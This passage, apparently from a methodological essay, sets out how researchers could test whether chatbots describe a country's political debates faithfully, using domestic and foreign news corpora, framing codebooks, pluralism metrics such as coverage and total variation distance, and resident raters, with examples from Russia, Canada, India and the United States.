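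The index also treats a contradiction like an omission. Sharma and colleagues sorted facts in documents about the same event into shared, exclusive and contradictory ones. If domestic newspapers report 200 closures and foreign ones 300, an answer that gives 300 contradicts the domestic claim, and the tester should count this separately from omissions.

Comparing claims alone can also miss an answer's frame. In Smirnov's test, ChatGPT's Russian and Ukrainian analyses of one document gave the same basic facts but described its authors very differently. If all of an answer's claims appear in both corpora, $D$ and $F$ are both zero and the index is undefined. The answer may still have taken its frame from one side, so terms, quoted people and frames each need their own score.

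### Frame categories made for American news

Researchers usually identify frames with a codebook, a list of categories with instructions for applying them. One of the best known has 15 categories, such as "economic", "morality" and "fairness and equality". Researchers developed it for American debates on immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage, and later extended it to gun control, the death penalty and climate.

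In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) tested the categories on 300 short political and economic articles from the Brazilian news site G1. Two master's students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, chose the main frame of each article and discussed their disagreements after each of four rounds. Their final agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.78).

The categories fitted Brazil less well than this suggests. The students never used "cultural identity", and they used six others, including "morality" and "public opinion", fewer than 20 times each. That could be partly because the Brazilian articles covered different subjects from the American ones. The students also tended to fall back on general categories such as "economic" when an issue was new to the codebook, and Daffara and colleagues point out that this may have raised agreement between them.

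Broad categories can hide differences between domestic and foreign coverage even when two coders agree on every article. Domestic newspapers might argue that closing schools would free money for teachers' pay, while foreign ones argue that it would ruin the minority's villages. If the coders label both arguments "economic", the two sets of articles will seem to have the same frame.

More specific categories can reveal such differences. Daffara and colleagues cite a study of migration news by Mendelsohn and colleagues, in which the category "cultural identity" was only slightly more common in liberal texts. When the researchers split it into two categories, cultural diversity as a benefit and threats to national cohesion, liberals mostly used the first and conservatives the second. But those categories would be useless for analyzing coverage of school closures.

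Daffara and colleagues conclude that the 15 categories remain usable if the instructions are revised, for instance by replacing Medicare with Brazil's Bolsa Família welfare programme as an example. That may be enough to compare many countries in broad terms. But to separate domestic from foreign coverage of one dispute, I expect a tester would need categories drawn from both corpora. If the categories came from only one corpus, the tester would have to force arguments from the other into categories that weren't made for them.

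### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a domestic dispute, but several have carried out parts of it, mostly on Russia and Ukraine.

Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, come closest to scoring answers against two bodies of text. They wrote neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented reference texts from news outlets and Telegram channels. They then prompted several models in different ways to write about the events, and measured whether each response was closer in meaning to the Russian or the Ukrainian text. They also checked the responses for five kinds of propaganda technique, including emotional manipulation and the choice of place names.

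Each model's leaning was stable across prompts, and standard tests of factual accuracy didn't detect it. This is good evidence that comparing answers with reference texts can reveal leanings that fact-checking misses. But a distance score alone doesn't show which argument moved an answer towards one side. The two sides are also countries at war, so the test measures which government's or society's account a model's answers are closer to. To study a domestic dispute, researchers would need to replace the Russian and Ukrainian texts with domestic and foreign texts about the same event, and include more than one domestic side.

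*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* examines in more detail how two corpora differ, but it doesn't compare chatbots' answers with them. In one analysis, software tried to identify whether an English article about Crimea came from a Russian or a Ukrainian outlet by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. At each step, it chose from a bank of 19 the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the source. For 93.9% of the articles, it asked whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia, and for 85.7%, it asked whether the article focused on diplomatic negotiations.

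A tester could ask the same questions about a chatbot's answer and see which country the software assigns it to. Anyone could then see which features of the answer decided the result. But the software can find only differences that its 19 questions cover. The articles also come from state-controlled outlets, so they mostly leave out what Russians or Ukrainians argue about among themselves.

Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *Happenstance*, matched comments on the forum site Reddit with narratives from ten pro-Russian propaganda websites. They found matches for 39.6% of comments on r/Russia and 8.86% on r/politics. The r/politics figure is a useful baseline because some people will discuss the same subjects without having read the websites. The same method could work on chatbots' answers, but researchers would need a second reference corpus to tell whether an answer resembled Russian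 state media more than other coverage of the war in Ukraine.

*What does AI think about Ukraine?*, from the Ukrainian site Texty, tests models on questions that Ukrainians themselves debate. One question offers four statements on national identity. The researchers themselves assigned the label "Ukrainian perspective" to the statement that Ukraine has a strong identity distinct from Russia's, and "Western neutrality" to the statement that internal divisions and outside pressure have challenged that identity. Ukrainian writers may well worry about internal divisions too, and a reference corpus of domestic coverage would show how often they do.

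### Insider and outsider viewpoints

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) tested whether models write about a country as an insider or an outsider. Its 4,000 prompts asked a model to play a reporter interviewing someone about culture in one of ten countries. An LLM judge then decided whether the reporter's language suggested an outsider to the interviewee's culture. The table gives the share of interviews in which the judge labeled the reporter an outsider, for four of the countries.

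| | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 39.5% | 48.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 20.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 18.9% | 44.8% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 47.7% | 51.6% | 79.2% |

The words most typical of each country's interviews fit this pattern. They included "individualism" and "systemic" for the United States, "piety" and "lantern" for China, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea.

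The prompts are in English, so a model might reasonably portray the reporter in New York as American and the one in Port Moresby as foreign. The test also measures a reporter's manner instead of the content of a political debate. A foreign correspondent can report a country's arguments more fully than a reporter who sounds local.

Wan and colleagues first tried to close the gap by giving GPT-4o material about each culture from Wikipedia or Reddit, which didn't help. Instructions about fairness worked better, but mainly by making the reporter an outsider nearly everywhere. In a smaller sample, Qwen's outsider share rose from 4% to 89% for the United States and from 47% to 98% for India. This narrowed the gap but made the answers worse for anyone looking for an Indian viewpoint. An index of domestic and foreign claims could mislead in the same way if testers looked only for equal scores across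 countries.

### Reprints, unequal corpora and translation

Reprinted news agency reports can hide foreign influence on an answer. Suppose a domestic newspaper reprints an Associated Press report that contains two of the four foreign claims in the school example. Those claims now appear in both corpora, and the index rises from −0.6 to −0.33 although the answer hasn't changed. The tester could assign agency reports to the agency's home country, or run the test with and without them. Running the test both ways is probably better, because domestic readers do see those reports and may take up their arguments.

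Web collections also contain many copies of the same page because crawlers revisit pages. Keeping one copy per web address reduces the English part of the state-media collection from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the part in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. Counting articles without removing the copies would therefore give the English ones far too much weight.

Unequal corpora can distort the index even without duplicates. If the foreign corpus in the school example contained 40 distinctive claims, the answer would cover 4 of them, the same one-in-ten share as for domestic claims. The index would still be −0.6, only because there were more foreign claims to choose from. The index should therefore appear next to the share of each side's distinctive claims that the answer covers.

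Most topics can contain claims from only one country, which leaves nothing to compare. In the English articles from Russian and Ukrainian state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contain only Russian claims. In the articles in the countries' own languages, 236 of 247 topics contain claims from both.

Whether a corpus is balanced also depends on whether one counts articles or claims. Russian outlets supply 63% of the articles in the two native languages but only 50% of the claims, because the models extracted more claims from each Ukrainian article. Taking an equal number of articles from each side would still leave the claims unbalanced, so a tester should check both counts.

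A language model translated the claims in the native-language articles into English as it extracted them. This makes matching easier but can erase differences in wording. If two rival names for a policy were translated into the same English phrase, the tester would lose the evidence they wanted. Translation harms claims less than terms, which are better compared in the original language.

Matching texts across languages without translation can make their content seem more different than it is. Chen measured how far apart an embedding model placed the opening sections of matching Wikipedia articles in 20 languages. For neutral subjects such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, the average distance ranged from 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Much of that difference must come from the software or from general habits of writing, since these subjects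 aren't disputed between languages.

Chen's remedy is to subtract the average distance for neutral subjects in the same pair of languages. If $d$ is the distance between two articles on concept $c$ in languages $i$ and $j$, and $b$ is that average, then

$$e(c,i,j) = d(c,i,j) - b(i,j)$$

A Hindi and a Chinese article at a distance of 0.40 would be only 0.011 further apart than neutral articles in those languages. A Persian and an Indonesian article at a distance of 0.20 would be 0.093 further apart than neutral articles in their languages, although their raw distance is half as large.

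A tester who compares a Hindi answer with a Hindi domestic corpus and an English foreign one needs this kind of correction, because otherwise the answer may seem domestic only because it is in Hindi. After applying the correction, Chen found that political articles were on average about as far apart as neutral ones, but those on censorship and refugees differed much more than those on democracy and human rights. Testing one specific dispute may therefore reveal differences that don't show up in an average across political topics.

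### Errors by judges and coders

The embedding model can have its own slant. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, used 12 embedding models from Chinese-origin families and 10 from Western-origin families to score the same texts about Palestine. The average probability that a text was subjective was 0.109 higher with the Western-origin models. The texts were AI-generated, and the two groups differ in more than their origin, so the result doesn't prove that nationality caused the gap, but it is a good reason to repeat the matching with a second embedding model.

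LLM judges have trouble identifying political slant even in American news. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to label 12,000 articles, split equally among the three categories. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models chose "center" too often. Some of the errors may come from the reference labels, which are coarse. But a judge that overuses "center" might describe both a domestic and a foreign frame as balanced and miss the difference between them.

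Judges can also disagree about the same news coverage. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, where they used several models to label Guardian and BBC coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Wan and colleagues tried seven judges for the insider test. The best, o4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.53 with two student annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.16. The students' kappa with each other was only 0.60, so their labels did not give the judges a clear standard to match.

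Judges shouldn't know which country a text comes from. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under different descriptions of the author. All four agreed less when the author was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek's model had the largest drop, about 24 percentage points on politics and international relations. Its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

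*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes one way to guard against this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared Russian and Ukrainian claims about Crimea, the claims were labelled "Source A" and "Source B" in random order. This helps, but a judge can often guess where a phrase such as "illegally annexed" comes from. It is also worth repeating runs. *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models changed a small fraction of their labels when given identical inputs again.

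Human coders make different mistakes, even when they are fluent in the language. In the Brazilian study, a Portuguese student and a Brazilian student, both Portuguese speakers, coded an article about an increase in "bolsas", which meant student scholarships. The Portuguese student associated the word with the stock exchange and labelled the article "economic". The Brazilian student knew that access to scholarships was a major issue in Brazil and chose the category for policy proposals. The Portuguese student also had to look up the abbreviation STF, which any follower of Brazilian politics would recognise as the Supreme Court.

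Coders from the country will understand more, but they may also favor one side in the dispute. In the school example, a supporter of the closures might code the two-hour bus journey as a minor practical detail, while a parent in one of the villages might code it as an injustice. The tester could recruit one coder from each camp and one from abroad, and have all three label the same articles without seeing the outlets' names. If the two domestic coders agree and the foreign one doesn't, the foreign coder has probably missed something local. If the domestic coders disagree, the tester should keep both labels, because the disagreement may be part of the debate the test is meant to measure.

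## What a faithful account of a country's debate would require

A tester can measure how closely an answer resembles domestic coverage without knowing how closely it should resemble it. Suppose 80% of a country's people support closing village schools and 20% oppose it. An answer could give the opponents a fifth of the space because they are a fifth of the public, or half of it because theirs is one of two positions.

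Media researchers have long faced the same problem in studying newspapers. The Dutch communication scholar Jan van Cuilenburg distinguished reflective diversity, where the media give each opinion space in proportion to its support, from open diversity, where they give all opinions equal space. Karppinen, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, describes a widely shared ideal that includes both, in which journalism should reflect society's interests and values and give access to the widest possible range of voices. In the school example, though, moving an answer towards one half of that ideal moves it away from the other. *Responsieve diversiteit* (2020), a Dutch article on news diversity, calls the reflective version obsolete and argues that journalists should represent all opinions equally and put them in perspective for citizens.

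*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI models. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers. The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper also describes steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully takes on whatever perspective the user specifies.

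The table lists five standards for an account of a country's debate.

| An answer should | A tester would compare it with |
|---|---|
| Match public opinion | Survey results |
| Match the balance of domestic coverage | A domestic reference corpus |
| State every substantial position | A list of positions that residents hold |
| Describe each side as its supporters would | The supporters' own judgement |
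| Name who says what, and where the account comes from | The sources themselves |

### Matching public opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys into a test for language models. They compared nine models with the general public and with 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", agreement is

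$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the smallest average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the public's. If everyone in the survey chooses the first of four answers, a model that always chooses the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always chooses the fourth scores 0.

On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still score newer models against surveys in much the same way.

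Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, ran a similar test using 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. Asking their model how someone from Russia would answer brought its answers closest to Russian opinion on average, while asking the questions in Russian did not. But asking how someone from Russia would answer could also produce a stereotype. When asked this way about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a 73.9% probability, though only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

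A model could match a survey perfectly and still not describe the debate. If 61% of Americans want stricter gun laws, it could match them by arguing for stricter laws in 61 conversations out of 100 and for something else in the other 39. Someone who asked once would hear only one side. Reporting the percentages instead would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why people disagree.

Choosing which population answers should reflect is another difficulty. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, assume that answers should align with particular groups or periods, depending on the user's language. For an English question about India, the relevant group could be Indians, Americans or Nigerians. Santurkar and colleagues caution that exactly matching the American public may not be desirable, and ask developers not to optimise for their scores indiscriminately.

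### Matching the balance of domestic coverage

The second standard replaces the survey with the press. If $P(y)$ is the share of domestic coverage that goes to argument $y$ and $Q(y)$ is its share of the answer, a tester can use the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Suppose newspapers give 50% of their coverage of the school closures to bus journeys, 30% to teachers' pay and 20% to the mayors who would lose schools. An answer that gives these subjects 20%, 30% and 50% is at a distance of 0.3 from that coverage, because 30% of the answer would have to change subject to match it.

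A model's prediction can be a small distance from people's actual answers and still leave out an important view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model omits the answer that one person in ten gave.

The main problem with this standard is that it rewards an answer for copying the faults of the press. If the government's allies own most of the newspapers, an answer that repeats what those newspapers say gets the best score. Even a free press gives space to whatever is new or dramatic, which may not be what most people care about. An answer's distance from domestic coverage and from foreign coverage is still worth calculating to show which it resembles more, but closeness to domestic coverage is a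 poor target.

### Stating every substantial position

Scoring the third standard requires a list of the positions that people hold. If $H$ is that list and $M$ is the set of positions in the answer, Wu and Bodhwani define

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

If residents hold five positions and an answer states four, three of which residents actually hold, its coverage is 60% (three of five) and its validity is 75% (three of four). Without the validity figure, a model could improve its score by adding positions that nobody holds.

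In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people produce the list of viewpoints. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the country's population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person received three of 60 questions, wrote their own view, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

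They found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer reflects only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. If all viewpoints count equally, the answer scores 0.33 because it covers two of the six. If each viewpoint counts in proportion to its supporters, the same answer scores 0.66. The first scoring method resembles van Cuilenburg's open diversity, and the second resembles his reflective diversity.

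The models' unweighted scores, averaged over all 60 questions, ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would be only 0.687. But 45 of the questions came from a set on subjects such as work, religion and family. On the 15 political questions, the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.36.

These low scores may exaggerate the problem for people who want a description of a debate. The researchers asked what should be done, for example whether the government should impose stricter gun control. A chatbot asked what Americans disagree about might well list more of the viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* also tested models from early 2025, so its results don't show how current ones would do.

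Training already pushes models towards covering several views at once. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that alignment, the tuning that makes a model helpful, shifts its output towards longer responses that combine what would otherwise be several separate answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this an explicit aim of training. But some positions may still be missing. *POW* (2025), an audit of which political positions models will argue for, found that most were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian views of either left or right, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Such a model would struggle to describe the debate in a country where one of those views is mainstream.

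Somebody also has to decide which positions are substantial. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list leads to false balance, where a fringe view seems as well supported as a common one. They suggest stating how much support each position has. A tester can also rig the list by dividing "keep the schools open" into one position about buses and another about village life, so that opponents of the closures count twice. Setting a minimum level of support before collecting any answers would limit this, though choosing the level would still be a judgement.

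### Describing a side so that its supporters would recognise it

An answer can mention every position and still caricature some of them. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test for this on the blog Econlib (2011). Someone passes his ideological Turing test if they can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.

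If Caplan's imitation were perfect, voters could only guess, and about one in six would pick him. To test a chatbot, researchers could mix its description of one side with five written by real supporters, then ask other supporters to identify the chatbot's.

Noah Smith, also an economist, objected on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that people can pass the test by reciting lines they don't understand. He showed this with a passage copied from a website on Austrian economics that made no sense to him. This hardly matters for a chatbot, because the reader needs an accurate statement of the view whether or not the model understands it. His other objection, that the test pressures people to adopt their opponents' terms and premises, is more of a problem. Supporters of Israel's judicial plan call it a "reform", while some opponents call it a "regime coup". No single neutral paragraph will sound right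 to both, so the answer has to give each side's view in its own words and say whose words they are.

In an early attempt at the test, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger imitated a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than thought he had succeeded. He attributes this partly to leaving out the aggressive rhetoric that many liberals use. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by adding insults. Testers can reduce this incentive by asking real supporters for the best case for their side instead of collecting their online posts.

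*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from the developer Anthropic, also says that Claude should be able to pass the test. But in its evaluation, a model compares responses to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare, to check whether both sides get equally good help. The requests are mainly about American politics, and nobody asked supporters of either side whether they recognised their own views in the responses.

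### Naming who says what

An answer meets the fifth standard if it attributes each contested claim to someone and states where that source stands. "Critics call the law discriminatory" fails, because the critics could be Indian opposition parties or London newspapers. A tester can calculate the share of contested claims in an answer that are attributed specifically and correctly.

Naming an outlet is often not enough. Someone who has never heard of Dainik Jagran won't learn from its name that it mostly backed the BJP's position on the citizenship law. A few words about the outlet's owner or political leaning would help, especially with partisan sites made to look like local news.

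Attribution doesn't ensure a fair selection. An answer could attribute every claim correctly but draw them all from four people in the same camp. It can also become so crowded with names that readers lose the argument. The fifth standard therefore works best as an addition to the third and fourth. Coverage puts the positions in the answer, supporters can check the descriptions, and attribution lets readers judge where each position comes from.

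### Four countries, four kinds of difficulty

American gun control is about the easiest debate to report faithfully, because the press is free, most of the debate is in English, and there are plenty of surveys. All five standards are usable, yet models still do badly. In the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524 on the measure that weights viewpoints by their support. A model could score 0.524 by covering only the largest group on every question, so these seven often failed to satisfy even that group.

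Sounding neutral may not help a model represent a country's debate. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more partisan in a separate study of political slant, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.36), but the suggested explanation is plausible: a bland, centrist answer can look unbiased because it leaves out the views that people hold.

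In Russia, the government controls the main domestic media, and many critical journalists work in exile, including those at Meduza, a news site based in Latvia. An answer that matched the balance of domestic coverage would mostly repeat the government's case on the war in Ukraine. Surveys are little help, since people may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Exiled outlets can report positions missing from domestic media, but they can't reliably show how many people in Russia share them. They can also miss disagreements among the war's supporters.

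A chatbot can best describe political debate in Russia by attributing what it reports to state media or exiled journalists, and by saying that the law limits what anyone inside Russia can publish. If it doesn't mention the legal limits, a reader may take silence for agreement. Classifying outlets by where their publisher is based would count Meduza as Latvian, so a tester who wants a high share of domestic sources would penalise a chatbot for citing Russians writing for Russians. It makes more sense to report exiled outlets as a separate category.

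Canada is a difficult case because some of its debates take place largely separately in French and English, such as the one over Quebec's 2019 secularism law, which bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. A national average can be badly misleading in such a case. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the national figure of 50% exactly.

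Coverage pooled across languages has the same weakness. If an answer includes nine of the ten positions found in English and two of the five found in French, its overall coverage is 73%, but it has missed most of the French debate. A tester should score each language community separately and report the lowest score. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria and measured coverage of viewpoints by country or by group within a population.

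The prompt language shouldn't decide which community's arguments the user gets. Someone who asks about the Quebec law in French needs to get the arguments of English-speaking Canadians too. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest this won't happen by itself, since answers to broad questions mostly followed documents in the language of the question.

India's citizenship law is a harder case because foreign criticism became part of the domestic argument. ThePrint collected the foreign headlines for Indian readers, and Inukonda attacked Western coverage of the Delhi riots in an essay. A faithful account would therefore include the foreign criticism, even if leaving it out would seem more "domestic", but would not endorse it, because that would take a side in the argument.

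Many Indians called the law anti-Muslim for their own reasons. If a tester marks that claim as a foreign frame because it appears more often in London newspapers, the tester repeats a familiar accusation against government critics, that they speak for outsiders. The answer needs to show which criticisms came from abroad, which ones Indians made independently, and how the law's supporters responded to each.

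### The argument for putting domestic sources first

Many people would say that a chatbot should turn first to a country's own sources. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Someone who asks what a country is arguing about wants to know the arguments that people there make.
2. Domestic outlets carry most of those arguments.
3. Foreign outlets select and reword them for readers abroad.
4. Chatbot users usually can't see that selection, so they can't correct for it.
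5. A chatbot should therefore use domestic sources first, and foreign ones where they add something.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only one kind of question. People also ask whether a law is fair or how many protesters died, and the best source for those questions could come from any country.

Decent evidence supports the third point. In the Hong Kong study, for example, the New York Times drew its sources from the protest movement far more often than Ming Pao did. The fourth point follows from how few people click through to the original articles, though it would be weaker if the chatbot named its sources properly.

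Kerche and colleagues also make a democratic argument for domestic news, citing research that links a decline in domestic political coverage to lower political knowledge and participation, and to more corruption. This is a good reason to help Brazilians find Brazilian journalism, but it doesn't show that Brazilian journalism gives a foreigner the more accurate account of Brazil.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Under censorship, domestic outlets carry only the arguments that the government allows. The correlation with press freedom that Waight and colleagues found suggests that chatbots repeat this restricted set of arguments.

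Missing criticism can also distort comparisons between countries. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with the World Press Freedom Index. The models rated most countries as less free than the index does, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. The gap was largest in the freest countries. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries publish a lot of criticism of their own institutions, while censored journalists can't, so the training text makes free countries look worse than they are. But a model that avoids the top of the scale would produce the same pattern, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

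Newspaper ownership can narrow a country's debate even without censorship. If a few business families own the main newspapers and depend on government contracts, their editors may all avoid the same stories. A foreign newspaper doesn't need those contracts, and it can pay for investigations that a small domestic newsroom can't afford, or follow money across borders. In 2016, Iceland's prime minister stepped down after the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore company records, revealed his family's link to an offshore company. A Swedish broadcaster and an Icelandic journalist had jointly confronted him about it in an interview, which is hard to classify as either foreign or domestic coverage.

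Distance can also help foreign reporters. A correspondent with no stake in the dispute may notice something that everyone at home takes for granted, or report on a minority that the national papers ignore. Foreign papers agreed more closely with the Catalan papers than the Madrid papers did about who was attacking whom in the dispute over Catalonia.

Foreign correspondents who are detached from the politics of the country they cover are usually close to the politics of another. Kerche and colleagues cite research showing that international media can present narratives that align with multinational institutions and oppose mainstream local news. A newspaper's interest in a country may also change with its home government's foreign policy. Foreign newsrooms have few reporters in most places, and those reporters are likely to spend more time with English-speaking contacts in the capital than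 with farmers. A newspaper may publish an excellent small investigation into an offshore company but miss a two-year argument about school buses.

When a user asks what people in a country disagree about, and its press is reasonably free, a chatbot should therefore begin with domestic sources from several camps, though the argument for domestic priority doesn't support a quota. That argument weakens as censorship or concentrated ownership increases. The chatbot should then rely more on exiled and foreign outlets and tell the reader why. The argument also doesn't justify preferring a domestic source on a question of fact when a foreign one has better evidence.

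### What people argue and what is true

Reporting a claim is different from agreeing with it. In the invented school dispute, suppose opponents say that some children would spend two hours a day on a bus, but the published timetable puts the longest daily total at 70 minutes. A faithful answer has to include the two-hour claim, because it is a large part of why people are angry and omitting it would misreport the debate. The answer also has to give the timetable's figure, so that readers aren't misled about how long children would spend on the bus.

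Two sentences can be enough to report an argument, the evidence and what is still in dispute: "Opponents say that some children would spend two hours a day travelling. The published timetable gives a maximum of 70 minutes, which opponents say leaves out the walk to the stop."

The distinction also fills a gap in the third standard. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. The second condition allows popular falsehoods, which a description of the debate should include, but only as things that people say. Anthropic likewise lists factual accuracy as a separate aim from giving the best case for each viewpoint.

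Testers can keep two scores. The first counts how many of the country's substantial arguments appear in the answer, including mistaken ones. The second measures how many of the claims the answer states as fact are correct, and whether it gives the available evidence on any false claims it reports. Both are needed because a chatbot could do well on the first by repeating everything, or on the second by saying almost nothing about what people believe.

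Fact-checking can introduce a slant. If an answer checks only the opponents' figures, the supporters will look more honest even if every sentence is true. A fairer rule is to check the claims that matter most to each side's case. The evidence used to check them also needs attribution, because it may come from one of the parties, as official statistics do when the government is defending its own policy.

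Many claims in a political debate can't be settled by evidence alone. An answer can state as fact which migrants India's citizenship law covers, but whether the law is a just response to persecution depends partly on values. An answer should distinguish the two kinds of claim, because readers could otherwise take "disputed" to mean either that the evidence is unclear or that people want different things.

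### Asking residents to rate the answers

Residents from opposing sides are better judges of whether an answer represents them than an outside coder or an LLM. The procedure of Poole-Dayan and colleagues is a good starting point. Raters write down their own views before reading the answer, so that it doesn't influence them, and then vote on one another's statements. Grouping raters by their votes can reveal a third position that party labels would hide, such as that of the protesters in Assam. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes an alternative that doesn't need groups, which estimates the whole range of human responses and looks for regions that the models' answers miss.

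Each question needs many more raters than a national survey usually assigns to it. In one survey, 1,208 people each answered three of 60 questions, so about 60 people rated each question. If 5% of them held a viewpoint, only about three raters represented it. A tester who wants 30 raters from such a group needs 600 people per question or has to recruit members of the group directly.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which outlets it used, because knowing might change how they judge it. A blogger on The Volokh Conspiracy thought his readers were more on their guard because they knew he was a libertarian. Each rater could say whether the answer represents their view, whether it describes their side as they would, and what is missing. Raters from the other side should grade the description of that side.

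Evaluators should collect answers to several versions of each prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that changing only the contested terms in a question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their belief. A model that satisfies both camps when the question is neutral may fail to do so when a supporter asks about "the reform" and says they favour it.

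Averaging the ratings would hide the most useful information, which is how much the groups differ. Suppose supporters of a policy rate an answer 4.6 out of 5 and opponents rate it 2.0. Its average is 3.3, the same as for an answer that both sides rate 3.3, but the first answer states one case well and the other badly. The tester should publish each group's rating and compare models by the lowest one.

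Partisans often see neutral coverage as hostile to their side, so even a good answer may not score 5. For comparison, testers can have each group rate a description written by one of its own members, without telling the raters who wrote it. If a group gives that description 4.1, an answer it rates 3.9 is about as good as the group is likely to accept. If it gives the description 2.5, its members probably don't share a single view, and the tester should look for two groups.

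Sometimes no rewrite will satisfy both sides, as when one says the answer states its case well and the other says it gives that case too much room. The tester should record this as a disagreement about balance and not mark the answer down for it. If the two sides disagree about a fact, such as the length of the bus journey, the tester should settle it by evidence rather than votes. If they disagree about what to call the policy, the answer can use both names and say who uses each.

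LLM judges would make this cheaper, but so far they are a weak substitute for human raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions from their written views and their ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 from averaging each person's ratings of the other seven models.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores for the models. But in each run they replaced only one model's human ratings with predicted ones and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is about 0.26. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks seventh by human score but first by Gemini's predicted score.

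High agreement between LLM judges doesn't show that their judgements are right. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of its judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models may agree more because they are more careful or because they share a blind spot. When the raters are residents from opposing sides of a debate, some disagreement is a sign that the tester recruited people who represent those sides.

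In Russia, asking people to rate criticism of the government could put them in danger. Researchers could recruit recent emigrants and collect as little personal information as possible, but emigrants will be more critical than the people who stayed. A panel inside the country would overrepresent government supporters, who can usually take part more safely than opponents. Researchers would have to report the two panels separately because there is no sound way to combine them into a national score.
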